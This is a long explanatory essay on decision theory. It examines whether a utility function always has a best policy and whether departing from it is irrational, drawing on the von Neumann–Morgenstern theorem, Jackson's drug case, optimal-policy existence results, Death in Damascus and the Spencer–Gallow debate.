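# Whether a utility function always has a best path, and whether leaving that path is irrational

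## What does the claim say, and what does utility theory prove?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The agent can be a person, a firm or a machine. Much of the theory rests on the utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Economists use utility functions to model consumers, and some moral philosophers use something similar to work out which acts are right. Engineers use them to design artificial agents. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes how designers encode the behaviour they want in an objective function, which the agent must then maximise on average.

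All this encourages a certain picture of rational agency. Once an agent has a utility function, some course of action satisfies it best; a rational agent takes that course, and every other course is a mistake. The picture can seem too obvious to need an argument. Numbers come in order, so one option must have the highest number, and why would anyone pick a lower one? But the picture bundles together three claims that need separate arguments:

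1. A best path exists.
2. The best path is the only rational one.
3. Any departure from the best path is irrational.

"Path" here means what decision theorists call a policy, which is a complete plan for what the agent does in every situation it may meet. Suppose someone hears a forecast each morning, either "rain" or "dry", and then takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. That person has four possible policies: always take it, never take it, take it only on "rain", or take it only on "dry". A policy need not be sensible. With ten possible situations and two actions in each, there are 1,024 policies. Because a policy can assign different actions to different situations, people can change their behaviour without leaving their path. Someone who takes the umbrella on Monday and leaves it at home on Tuesday may be following the policy of taking it only on "rain".

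A single tie disproves the claim that only one path is rational. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman describes a shopper who is indifferent between a banana and a pineapple, the best options available to her. She takes the banana, but taking the pineapple would have been just as rational. She could also choose at random. Ortega and colleagues define a policy as optimal if it gives no probability to inferior actions, so she could toss any coin, fair or biased, which gives her infinitely many optimal policies.

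The tie also refutes the claim about departures as worded, because swapping the banana for the pineapple leaves a best path but isn't a mistake. The claim worth testing is that an agent is irrational if it leaves a best path for a *worse* one, which is what "departure" means from here on.

### Preferences and lotteries

An agent's preference relation compares options two at a time. The agent may prefer one option to the other, be indifferent between them, or, if its preferences are incomplete, not rank them. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option.

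Most choices have uncertain results, so utility theory describes options as lotteries. A lottery yields various outcomes with stated probabilities, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. Hausman gives the example of Amy, who sees a lost dog and wonders whether to approach it. She thinks that if she does, there is a 0.6 chance that she gets it back to its owner, a 0.3 chance that it runs away, and a 0.1 chance that it bites her and then runs away.

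The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Amy's utility is 10 for returning the dog, 0 for seeing it run off and −50 for the bite. Approaching then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = 1, which is more than the 0 she gets by walking on. If her utility for the bite is −80 instead, approaching has an expected utility of −2 and she does better to walk on, even though a bite is unlikely.

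A policy is a lottery as well. Once the agent has settled on a policy π, the chances in the world determine how likely each outcome o is, and the expected utility of the policy is

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The usual version of the picture is that a rational agent follows the policy for which this number is highest.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

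Someone might care about the worst case or the spread of the results, not just the average. The standard argument for using the average is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. They started from non-numerical preferences between lotteries and imposed four conditions, or axioms, on them. In the following list, L, M and N stand for any lotteries.

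1. Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, or prefers M to L, or is indifferent between them. LaValle (2020), in *Axioms of rationality*, glosses this as "You must be able to make up your mind."
2. Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M for the agent, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, such that a chance p of L and otherwise N is exactly as good as M.
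4. Independence: the agent prefers L to M if and only if it prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for every N and every p above zero.

Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks. Demski, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what an agent is), describes it as requiring that, for any option ranked between two gambles, some probabilistic mix of the two is equally good. This rules out prizes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could offset them. LaValle summarizes this as "There is no heaven or hell." Hausman gives the example of a man who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow fatal torture. Continuity implies that he would accept some chance of torture, however tiny, to get $100 rather than $10. Hausman asks whether he would be irrational to refuse any such chance.

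The idea behind independence is that a part shared by two lotteries should not affect the choice between them. If a coin lands tails, the agent gets N whichever lottery it picked, so only the prize for heads can make a difference. The notation also implicitly treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as the same option as the one-stage lottery with the same final chances. Hausman lists this assumption as a separate postulate. A person who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates it, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

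The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that if u works, the functions that work are exactly those of the form a × u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. The mathematics is not in dispute. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalised the result for a computer proof checker, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) did so in another system, covering both the function's existence and its uniqueness.

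Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. To build a utility scale for these outcomes, we can choose two of the numbers freely, so let u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), we offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. The agent prefers the lottery when p is close to 1 and prefers B when p is close to 0. By continuity, it is indifferent at some value of p in between. If that value is 0.7, then u(B) must equal the lottery's expected utility, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

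If we had set u(A) = 50 and u(C) = −50, the same answer would have given u(B) = 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × (−50) = 20. On both scales, though, the step from C up to B is 7/3 times the step from B up to A. Hausman compares this to temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and different-sized degrees, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both scales. It makes no sense to call B "70% as good" as A, just as it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10.

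The same construction shows why an agent who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. Add a fourth outcome D, which the agent finds exactly as good as a 0.4 chance of A and otherwise C, so that u(D) = 0.4. Suppose the agent compares an even chance of B or D with a lottery that gives a 0.6 chance of A and otherwise C. Independence lets us replace B and D with the lotteries the agent finds equally good. The even chance of B or D then becomes a two-stage lottery in which the total chance of A is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and the rest is C. The agent prefers the other lottery because its chance of A is higher, at 0.6. The 0.55 is also the expected utility of the even chance of B or D. With finitely many outcomes, where A is the best and C the worst, every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of A and otherwise C, and that chance of A is its expected utility. By completeness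 and transitivity, the agent ranks the original lotteries in the same order as the reduced ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that expected utility can represent a certain kind of preference between lotteries. This result is much too weak to show that a utility function always has a best path, or that leaving that path is irrational.

The four axioms restrict how an agent ranks lotteries, but not which lotteries are available. An agent can satisfy all four while facing an endless list of options, each better than the one before, so that no option is best. If the list is finite, a best policy always exists. Ortega and colleagues describe the obvious way to find one, which is to go through the list, compare each policy with the best so far, and keep whichever has the higher utility. This takes one evaluation per policy, so when the list is very long, an agent can evaluate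 only a negligible part of it. A best path can therefore exist even when the agent has no practical way to find it.

The theorem also does not show that an agent must satisfy the axioms. It is an "if and only if" statement, so an agent that breaks an axiom does not contradict it. LaValle considers a decision maker rational if it follows the axioms, but this is a definition, not an argument that breaking them is irrational. Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some pairs of options, and treats completeness as a condition for the theory to apply. He thinks the case for transitivity is much better, partly because others can drain money from an agent with circular preferences.

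There is also a less obvious gap between preference and choice. Even if an agent satisfies every axiom and knows which available option is best, the theorem concerns only what the agent *prefers*. Concluding what it should *do* requires the further premise that a rational agent chooses from the top of its ranking. Hausman lists this premise separately from the axioms, notes that one of the standard textbooks never states it explicitly, and regards it as questionable in its own right. The premise is also nearly the whole content of the claim that leaving the best path is irrational. Anyone who cites von Neumann and Morgenstern as having proved that claim has added the premise themselves.

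For an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem does give a precise account of what leaving the best path would be. The agent would be choosing an option with lower expected utility than another it could have had, which means choosing something it likes less. This is true even if the agent never calculates expected utility, because the axioms apply to the pattern of its preferences, whatever process produced them.

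### The best result and the best bet

So far "best" has meant "highest in expected utility". In ordinary speech, the best path is often the one that turns out best, which can be an entirely different path.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard example in 1991. Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness* quotes his version, in which a physician called Jill must choose one of three drugs to treat John's minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is sure to relieve the complaint, but not to cure it completely. Of drugs B and C, one would cure John completely and the other would kill him, and nobody can tell which. We can value relief at 80, a complete cure at 100 and death at 0, and assume that Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

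| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Drug A has the highest expected utility by a wide margin, but Jill knows when she prescribes it that it is not the best drug, because another drug beats it in each column. This result does not depend on an exact tie between B and C. If q is her probability that B is the cure, B has an expected utility of 100q and C has 100(1 − q), and A stays ahead as long as q is between 0.2 and 0.8.

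The value of 80 for relief is too low. On the scale built above, it would mean that Jill is indifferent between certain relief and a gamble with an 80% chance of a full cure and a 20% chance of death, and no sensible doctor would take that gamble to treat a rash. A realistic value would be very close to 100, which strengthens the case for A. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, uses 75 for the safe drug and 100 or −100 for the others. The expected utilities are then 75 and 0, so the safe drug still comes out ahead.

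Jackson was writing about moral rightness, but his argument also applies to rationality. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, quotes him as arguing that the fact that an action would have the best results cannot by itself guide an agent, because a guide has to be something the agent has in mind. When Jill acts, she can use only what is available to her at the time.

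*Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a book by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, explains why Jill's case is a problem for the view that she ought to prescribe whichever drug will in fact cure John, even though she doesn't know which one that is. The view works in simpler cases, where the cautious option might be the best one for all the doctor knows, so she can choose it without believing that she does wrong. But Jill knows that A is not the best drug, so on this view she would knowingly do what she ought not to do by prescribing it, even though A is what a conscientious doctor prescribes. Feldman reports that some utilitarians still judge whether an act is right by its actual result and recommend expected utility only as a way of deciding. They too would have her prescribe A.

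If "best path" means the path that turns out best, the claim about departures is false. Jill knowingly leaves that path, and it would be reckless for her not to. The claim could be true only if "best path" means the path with the highest expected utility, so "best" has that meaning from here on.

Switching from actual to expected utility does not make the best path easy to find. Feldman objects that maximising expected utility requires an agent to know its alternatives, every possible outcome of each, and the value and probability of every outcome, which is more than it needs to know to maximise actual utility. He found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on a website, and once he allowed for doses and combinations, Jill's three options became well over a million. His objection seems right about practical guidance, but it does not affect the verdict in Jackson's case, which already specifies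 the options and the numbers.

### Two readings of "utility"

The phrase "once an agent has a utility function" is still ambiguous. The function may summarize the agent's preferences, or it may be a goal that someone set in advance.

In the theorem, utility numbers record preferences that a person already has. Hausman insists that utility in this sense is not pleasure or usefulness, nor something people pursue alongside health or a faster internet connection. When his shopper chooses a banana over an apple, the banana gets the higher number because she prefers it, for whatever reason. She does not choose it because it contains more utility. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's hypothesis is formally identical to Daniel Bernoulli's from the eighteenth century, but has a somewhat different interpretation.

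Designers of artificial agents usually have the other reading in mind, and so do utilitarians who rank outcomes by the amount of happiness in them. On this reading, the function comes first, and the agent's preferences are supposed to follow it. The theorem supports this reading much less than people tend to assume. Suppose a rescue service has the goal of saving lives. One plan saves 40 people for certain, and another has an even chance of saving 100 or nobody. The second saves more lives on average, 50 against 40, but a service that prefers the first can satisfy all four axioms. Its utility might be the square root of the number of lives saved, which averages about 6.3 for the first plan and 5 for the second. The theorem guarantees that an agent who satisfies the axioms maximises the average of *some* function, but that function need not be the quantity someone named as the goal. A designer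 who wants the agent to maximise the average of that quantity has to stipulate it.

If we treat a utility function as a summary of whatever the agent does, no agent ever departs from its best path, and the claim that departing is irrational becomes empty. Ortega and colleagues note that a policy is optimal only relative to an objective, because we can construct an objective that any given policy maximises by assigning 1 to that policy and 0 to everything else. Hausman uses Romeo to show that preferences are not the same as choices. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, when he could still have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, we would have to say that he preferred death to eloping.

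"Irrational" means something different on each of the two readings. If utility summarises preferences that the agent has independently of its choices, an agent that leaves the best path chooses against its own preferences, and there is some reason to call it irrational. But an agent has this sort of utility function only if its preferences satisfy the axioms, so the claim does not apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps. If utility is a goal laid down in advance, the agent's preferences need not satisfy any axioms, and the designer can choose any function, including one that no available path maximises. An agent that falls short of the goal fails by the designer's standard, but whether it has also made a mistake by its own standard depends on whether it shares the goal.

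## When does a best path exist?

A finite list of options always has a best one, because an agent that keeps switching to something better must eventually run out of improvements.

With infinitely many options, an agent that keeps switching to a better one might never stop. Infinite sets of options are common. A person can put off a decision for any number of days, and an agent with no last day has infinitely many policies even if it chooses between only two actions each day. Only some of these sets have a best option, and a theorem from calculus explains much of the difference.

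### The extreme value theorem

By the extreme value theorem, a best option exists if the set of options is non-empty and compact and the utility function is upper semicontinuous.

"Non-empty" means that there is at least one option. An agent that has to respect constraints may have none. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a version of the theorem to prove that an agent under constraints has a best policy, and the proof requires that at least one policy satisfy all the constraints.

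A set is compact if every infinite sequence of options from it has a subsequence that closes in on some option in the set. The numbers from 0 to 100, with both ends included, form a compact set. The positive whole numbers don't, because the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on keeps growing, and no subsequence of it closes in on any number. The numbers from 0 up to but not including 100 don't either, because 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on close in on 100, which isn't in the set.

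Upper semicontinuity allows utility to jump up at the end of such a sequence, but not to drop. Suppose every number x below 100 is worth x. If 100 is worth 150, utility jumps up there, and 100 is the best option. If 100 is worth 0, utility drops, and no option is best even though the set includes both its ends. Textbooks usually assume a continuous function, which rules out jumps in both directions, but only drops can prevent a best option from existing.

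To prove this, let s be the least upper bound of the utilities, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number. Some sequence of options has utilities that approach s. Because the set is compact, a subsequence converges to an available option x. Utility can't drop in the limit, so u(x) is at least s. No utility exceeds s, so u(x) = s and x is a best option.

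The theorem's conditions guarantee a best option, but there can also be one when a condition fails. Suppose someone can name any positive number and gets less utility the further it is from 7. Their best option is 7, even though the set of positive numbers isn't compact. So when a condition fails, we have to check the particular case.

### Three ways to have no best option

Utility may have no upper bound. *The Number Choosing Game*, an online essay, describes a game in which you name any finite number x, gain x utility, and the game ends. Whatever you name, x + 1 would have been better, so no option is best. The essay defines perfect rationality as maximising utility and concludes that no agent could be perfectly rational in this game.

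Some readers objected that long numbers take time to say and that everyone dies eventually. The author stipulated that the game compensates players for the effort, which seems fair in a thought experiment about what logic alone allows. Another reader thought the result was ordinary. Linear programming looks for the largest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, and a problem may have an optimal solution, no solution, or solutions that improve without limit. The number game is of the third kind. Someone else objected that there can't be a utility maximiser where there is no maximum utility, so the essay had begged the question by equating rationality with maximising. Neither of these last two readers found a best number to name, but they disagree about what its absence implies about rationality. That depends on what it is rational to choose when every option has a better one.

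One commenter blamed the unbounded utility. The author replied with a version in which you can name any number below 100. Utility now has a least upper bound of 100, but no option reaches it. Naming 99.5 is better than naming 99, and naming 99.75 is better still. This version has no best move because the set of options isn't compact. If you could also name 100, that would be the best move.

Including the limit doesn't always give a best path. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* quotes the passage. Suppose drinking the wine in year n gives a utility of n/(n + 1), so the first three years give 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and never drinking it gives 0. The least upper bound is 1, but no path reaches it.

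The later the owner plans to drink the bottle, the longer that plan matches the plan never to drink it. The plans therefore converge on never drinking, which is also an available option, so the set of plans is compact. There is still no best plan, because utility rises towards 1 as the date gets later but is 0 if the owner never drinks. If never drinking were worth 1, perhaps because the owner loves having the finest bottle in the world, it would be the best plan.

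One reader of the number-choosing essay proposed a plan with the same drop in utility. He would recite digits forever, because stopping at any point gives up a larger number. But players collect their utility only when they stop, so he would earn nothing.

The essay's coin game combines the drop with unbounded utility. A player starts with 100 utility and decides how many times to flip a coin. Each head triples the total, and a single tail reduces it to 0. Committing to n flips has an expected utility of 100 × 1.5ⁿ, so every extra flip raises it. Ten flips have an expected utility of about 5,770, although the player has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping any utility. Committing to flip forever has an expected utility of 0, because a tail eventually comes up with probability 1.

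### A best year for the wine

Suppose the drinker discounts the future, so that each year of waiting multiplies the value of the wine by 0.9. Drinking in year n is then worth 0.9ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

| Year | Quality of the wine | Discount | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.810 | 0.540 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.656 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.590 | 0.492 |
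| 10 | 0.909 | 0.349 | 0.317 |

Year 3 is the best, with a value of about 0.547. Waiting from year n to year n + 1 improves the wine by a factor of 1 + 1/(n(n + 2)), but discounting multiplies the value by 0.9. Waiting therefore increases the value only if n(n + 2) is less than 9, which is true only for years 1 and 2, so no later year is better than year 3. In terms of the theorem, discounting has removed the drop, because the value of drinking in year n now approaches 0 as n grows, and never drinking is also worth 0.

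A more patient drinker waits longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, years 9 and 10 tie for best, and with 0.999 the best is year 31. There is a best year for every factor below 1, however close to 1 it is, but none when the factor is exactly 1.

This repair changes the utility function, because a drinker who discounts no longer cares only about the wine. The four axioms don't require an agent to discount. But a factor like 0.9 can represent the risk of death instead of impatience, a justification Lattimore and Hutter (2011) mention in *Time Consistent Discounting*. If the drinker has a 10% chance of dying in each year, the chance of surviving to drink in year n is 0.9ⁿ. The table above then gives the expected utilities for a drinker who doesn't discount at all, so that drinker also has a best year.

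### Policies with an infinite future

The wine calls for one decision. An agent in the general case acts at every step, observes something, and receives a reward, which is a number for how well things are going at that step. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a policy π as

V(π) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

where E is the expected value when the agent follows π, r₁ is the reward at step 1, and γ₁ is the weight that the agent gives to that step. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the value between 0 and 1 if every reward is. After some steps have passed, the same formula applies to the steps that remain. The optimal value is the least upper bound of the values of all policies, so it can exist even if no policy reaches it. An optimal policy is one that reaches it after every possible history.

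A best policy exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, the rewards stay within fixed bounds, and the weights have a finite sum. Geometric discounting meets the condition on weights. For example, the weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on add up to 9.

Even under these conditions there are infinitely many policies, so the argument for finite lists doesn't apply. But there are only finitely many ways to act over any fixed number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent has 2 ways to act over one step, 8 over two (a first action and a response to each observation), and 128 over three. Lattimore and Hutter use this finiteness to prove that a best policy exists. They treat two policies as close if they first differ only after many steps, and show that the set of policies is compact and that value is continuous.

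The argument starts with an infinite list of policies whose values approach the least upper bound. There are finitely many first actions, so infinitely many policies on the list share one. Among those, infinitely many also share their responses at the second step, and so on. The shared choices at every step make up a policy π. For any number of steps, some policies arbitrarily far down the list agree with π for at least that long. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the 44th step carries less than 1% of the total weight, so a policy that agrees with π for 44 steps differs from it in value by less than 0.01. Since policies far down the list have values as close to the least upper bound as we like, π cannot fall short of it by more than 0.01. Comparing more steps rules out any smaller shortfall in the same way, so π is optimal.

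The guarantee fails if any one of the conditions is dropped. An agent that can choose any number below 100 as its first reward has infinitely many actions and no best policy, whatever it does later. There may still be ε-optimal policies, which fall short of the least upper bound by no more than a chosen small amount ε. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that with bounded rewards and geometric discounting, such policies exist however many actions there are. If rewards are unbounded, discounting may not be enough. A wine that doubles in quality every year is worth 1.8ⁿ in year n to someone with a discount factor of 0.9, which grows without limit.

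If the weights don't have a finite sum, a best path may not exist. In the original EverBetter Wine, the agent can either wait each year, for a reward of 0, or drink in year n, for a reward of n/(n + 1), after which there are no more rewards. Although there are only two actions and every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy is optimal without discounting. Choosing the year at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. Many policies are nearly optimal, however, since any plan to drink in a fixed year from year 99 onwards gives a reward within 0.01 of the upper bound of 1.

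The wine example shows that Lattimore and Hutter state their theorem too broadly. They allow weights with an infinite sum, including no discounting at all, as long as the expected remaining rewards shrink to zero under each policy. The wine example without discounting meets this condition, because a plan to drink in year n yields no reward after year n, and the plan never to drink yields none at all. But the proof of continuity requires the remaining rewards to shrink at a common rate across all policies. Bounded rewards and a finite sum of weights ensure this, so the theorem holds in the discounted case.

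It also matters that the wine can be in infinitely many states, one for each age. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that when a decision process has finitely many states and actions, a single policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. The wine has no such policy, because its best year gets later and later as the discount factor approaches 1.

An agent could avoid discounting by maximising its long-run average reward. Majeed calls such agents "lazy", because the average ignores how long good rewards take to arrive. Receiving nothing for a million years and then 1 every year has the same long-run average as receiving 1 every year from the start. Averaging doesn't guarantee a best policy either. Suppose an investor can stop saving in any year n and then draw n/(n + 1) every year forever. The long-run average is n/(n + 1), so again it is always better to stop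 a year later.

Of the three conditions, the one on actions and observations is probably the easiest for a real agent to meet. Leike defends it by arguing that an agent takes in and gives out only a finite amount of information at each step. The condition on weights is more demanding because it restricts how much the agent cares about the distant future. The proof shows that a best policy exists when all three conditions hold, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can find one.

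### Near-optimality and changing plans

Leike points out that a policy that is optimal at the outset takes optimal actions in every situation it has some chance of reaching, but a nearly optimal policy can behave terribly later. If there is a 1% chance that the agent will someday have to choose between a value of 1 and a value of 0, a policy that would pick 0 loses only 0.01 in expectation at the start, but it loses the full value of 1 if the choice arises. Leike's definition of near-optimality therefore requires the policy to be within ε of the optimal value after every history.

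The existence theorem also assumes that the weights are fixed to particular dates. Lattimore and Hutter consider weights that move with the agent. Suppose the person with the wine counts this year and next year equally and ignores everything after that. In year 1 the choice is between 1/2 now and 2/3 next year, so the drinker plans to wait and drink in year 2. In year 2 the choice is between 2/3 and 3/4, so the drinker waits again, and the same happens every year. There is a best plan in every year, but a drinker who follows the first step of each one ends up with nothing.

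This drinker effectively has a new utility function every year. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent will stick to its plans in all environments if and only if its later weights for the remaining steps are its original weights multiplied by a constant. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, only geometric discounting meets this condition.

A drinker who foresees the problem can treat its future selves as players in a game and look for a policy that no single self would want to break. The two-year drinker has exactly two such policies. One is to drink in any odd-numbered year, which means drinking immediately for 1/2, and the other is to drink in any even-numbered year, which yields 2/3 in year 2. The first self prefers to wait for the even year, but not every later self considers that policy the best plan. For an agent like this, a path can be best only as of a certain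 year.

### When choosing an option counts against it

The proof for finite lists assumed that the utilities stay fixed while the agent compares them. Sometimes they change, and then the proof can fail even with two options. The best-known case is *Death in Damascus*, from Gibbard and Harper's paper *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

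Now suppose the man knows how the appointments work. Death has a book, written in advance from reliable predictions, that lists where each person will be. If the book lists the city the man goes to, he dies, and otherwise he lives. Let survival be worth 100 and death 0, and suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time, whichever city he chooses. Let p be the probability he gives to going to Aleppo. Then the probability that the book lists Aleppo is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

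Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate the value of each city. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, sums up causal decision theory as the view that you should do your best to improve the world you are in. Evidential decision theory is the view that you should give yourself good news about the world.

A causal decision theorist reasons that the book is already written and the man's journey can't change it. He survives in Aleppo if the book lists Damascus, so the expected utility of going to Aleppo is 100 × (0.9 − 0.8p), or 90 − 80p. The expected utility of going to Damascus is 10 + 80p.

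| Probability he gives to going to Aleppo | Expected utility of Aleppo | Expected utility of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 82 |

Each row has a best option because the list of options is finite. But the more confident he becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa, so the best option stops being the best as soon as he decides to take it.

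Evidential decision theory gives a stable answer. His chance of survival is 10% given that he goes to Aleppo and 10% given that he stays in Damascus, so both choices have an expected utility of 10. If the camel lowers his utility by 1 unit, he should stay. Causal decision theorists object that this method favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse.

Some causal decision theorists reply that the man hasn't finished deliberating. If he starts at p = 0.9, he sees that Damascus looks better and leans away from Aleppo. At 0.6 Damascus is still ahead, by 58 to 42, so he leans further. If he overshoots to 0.3, Aleppo leads by 66 to 34 and he leans back. He settles at 0.5, where both cities have an expected utility of 50 and he has no reason to move. This restores a stable ranking, in which both options are optimal. But he assigns each city a utility of 50 while knowing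 that he has only a 10% chance of surviving, because the prediction is 90% reliable whichever way he goes. He also still has to leave or stay, and once he is confident about which he will do, the other option looks better again.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced a different test, ratifiability. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. One decision rule that Schwarz describes is to choose the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility. The man in Damascus can't follow this rule, because neither of his options is ratifiable. If he supposes that he goes to Aleppo, then Aleppo is worth 10 and Damascus 90, and if he supposes that he stays, the values are reversed. Tossing a coin would be ratifiable if Death's book is equally likely to list either city when he tosses one, because supposing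 he tosses it, going to Aleppo, staying and tossing are all worth 50. If he has no coin, or if the predictions cover coins as well, he still has no ratifiable option.

The instability has led philosophers to ask whether it can be irrational to choose an option you know is best. Jack Spencer raised the question in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (2023), and Gallow replied in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*. Spencer defends the principle that if you know you will choose an option, and know that it is better than all your other options, then it is permissible to choose it. He calls the principle "undeniable" and uses it to argue against MaxRat, his name for a rule that Gallow and others have defended.

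MaxRat applies to choices between two options. For each option, you suppose that you choose it and work out how much better it would be than the alternative. You then take the option with the larger advantage. In Gallow's example, Amelia must choose between two envelopes, and a fairy godfather has correctly predicted her choice. If he predicted that she would take envelope *a*, he put $1 in *a* and nothing in *b*. If he predicted *b*, he put $2 in *b* and nothing in *a*. So *a* is $1 better than *b* supposing she takes *a*, and *b* is $2 better than *a* supposing she takes *b*. MaxRat therefore requires her to take *b*. But if Amelia knows that she will take *a*, she also knows that *a* contains $1 and *b* contains nothing. Spencer's principle then permits her to take *a*, while MaxRat forbids it.

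Gallow accepts that MaxRat conflicts with the principle, but argues that causal decision theory does too. Casey has envelopes *c* and *d*. If his fairy godmother predicted that he would take *c*, she put $1 in *c*, and if she predicted *d*, she put, say, $100 in *d*. Again the other envelope is empty. Casey is 99% confident that he will take *c*. The expected value of *c* is 0.99 × $1 = $0.99 and that of *d* is 0.01 × $100 = $1, so causal decision theory requires him to take *d*. But if he does know that he will take *c*, he also knows that *c* holds $1 and *d* is empty.

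Spencer and Gallow disagree about whether Casey can know this while leaving a 1% chance that he is wrong. Spencer denies that you can know one option to be better than another when its expected value is lower. Gallow thinks this confuses expecting something with calculating an average. Suppose you know that Grant is 6 feet tall, and you are 99% sure that Emilia is 5 feet tall, with a 1% chance that a growth ray has made her 200 feet tall. Her expected height is 6.95 feet, but you can still know that Grant is taller. In the same way, it can be rational to buy insurance that you know you won't need. Gallow's argument seems right if you can know something despite a small chance of error, but it fails if knowledge requires certainty.

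Casey's case is consistent with the claim that a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, because *d* is that option. The case is another version of Jackson's point about the best result and the best bet. Gallow's last example is harder to reconcile with the claim. Imogen's fairy godfather also predicts correctly. If he predicted that she would take envelope *i*, he put $10 in *j* and nothing in *i*. If he predicted *j*, he put $2 in *i* and $1 in *j*. Whichever envelope she takes, the other one holds more, just as the man in Damascus would always be safer in the other city.

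On Spencer's own theory, Imogen should take *j*, because she gets $1 if she takes *j* and nothing if she takes *i*. But if she knows that she will take *j*, she also knows that *i* contains $2, and *i* has the higher expected utility under causal decision theory. Spencer accepts that switching to *i* would still be irrational, and treats cases like hers as counterexamples to the simpler principle that you may always choose an option you know to be the best. He and Gallow therefore agree that choosing such an option can be irrational. They disagree about whether it can still be irrational when you also know that you will choose it.

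## What is it rational to choose when every option has a better one?

Players of the number game can know that no number is best, but they still have to name one. Whether the numbers are unbounded or have to stay below 100, players know when they name a number that they could have named a better one.

When every option has a better one, two claims about rationality that seem to belong together conflict. The first is that knowingly passing up a better option is irrational. The second is that people who have made no mistake can always avoid acting irrationally. The philosopher Joe Mintoff attributed both to an "optimising conception" of rationality in the abstract of a 1997 article, which appears in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Rational Dilemma'*. If the first claim is true, every option is an irrational choice, so the second claim is false.

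### Every choice is irrational

We could accept this result and call the game a rational dilemma, meaning a situation in which every available choice is irrational. The philosopher Michael Slote argued in 1986 and 1989 that such dilemmas are possible. Expected utility theory also makes every choice in this game irrational if we read it literally. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, states the theory's rule for action as a ban on any act that has lower expected utility than some alternative, and choosing any number breaks that rule.

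The verdict gives no guidance. When we call a choice irrational, we usually mean that the person should have chosen something else, and that the other choice would have been fine. Here a player who switches from 1,000 to 1,001 does better but still counts as irrational. In the below-100 game, someone who names 99.9999 is only 0.0001 short of the least upper bound, but gets the same verdict as someone who names 1. If dilemmas exist, an agent can also be irrational without having left a best path, because no best path existed.

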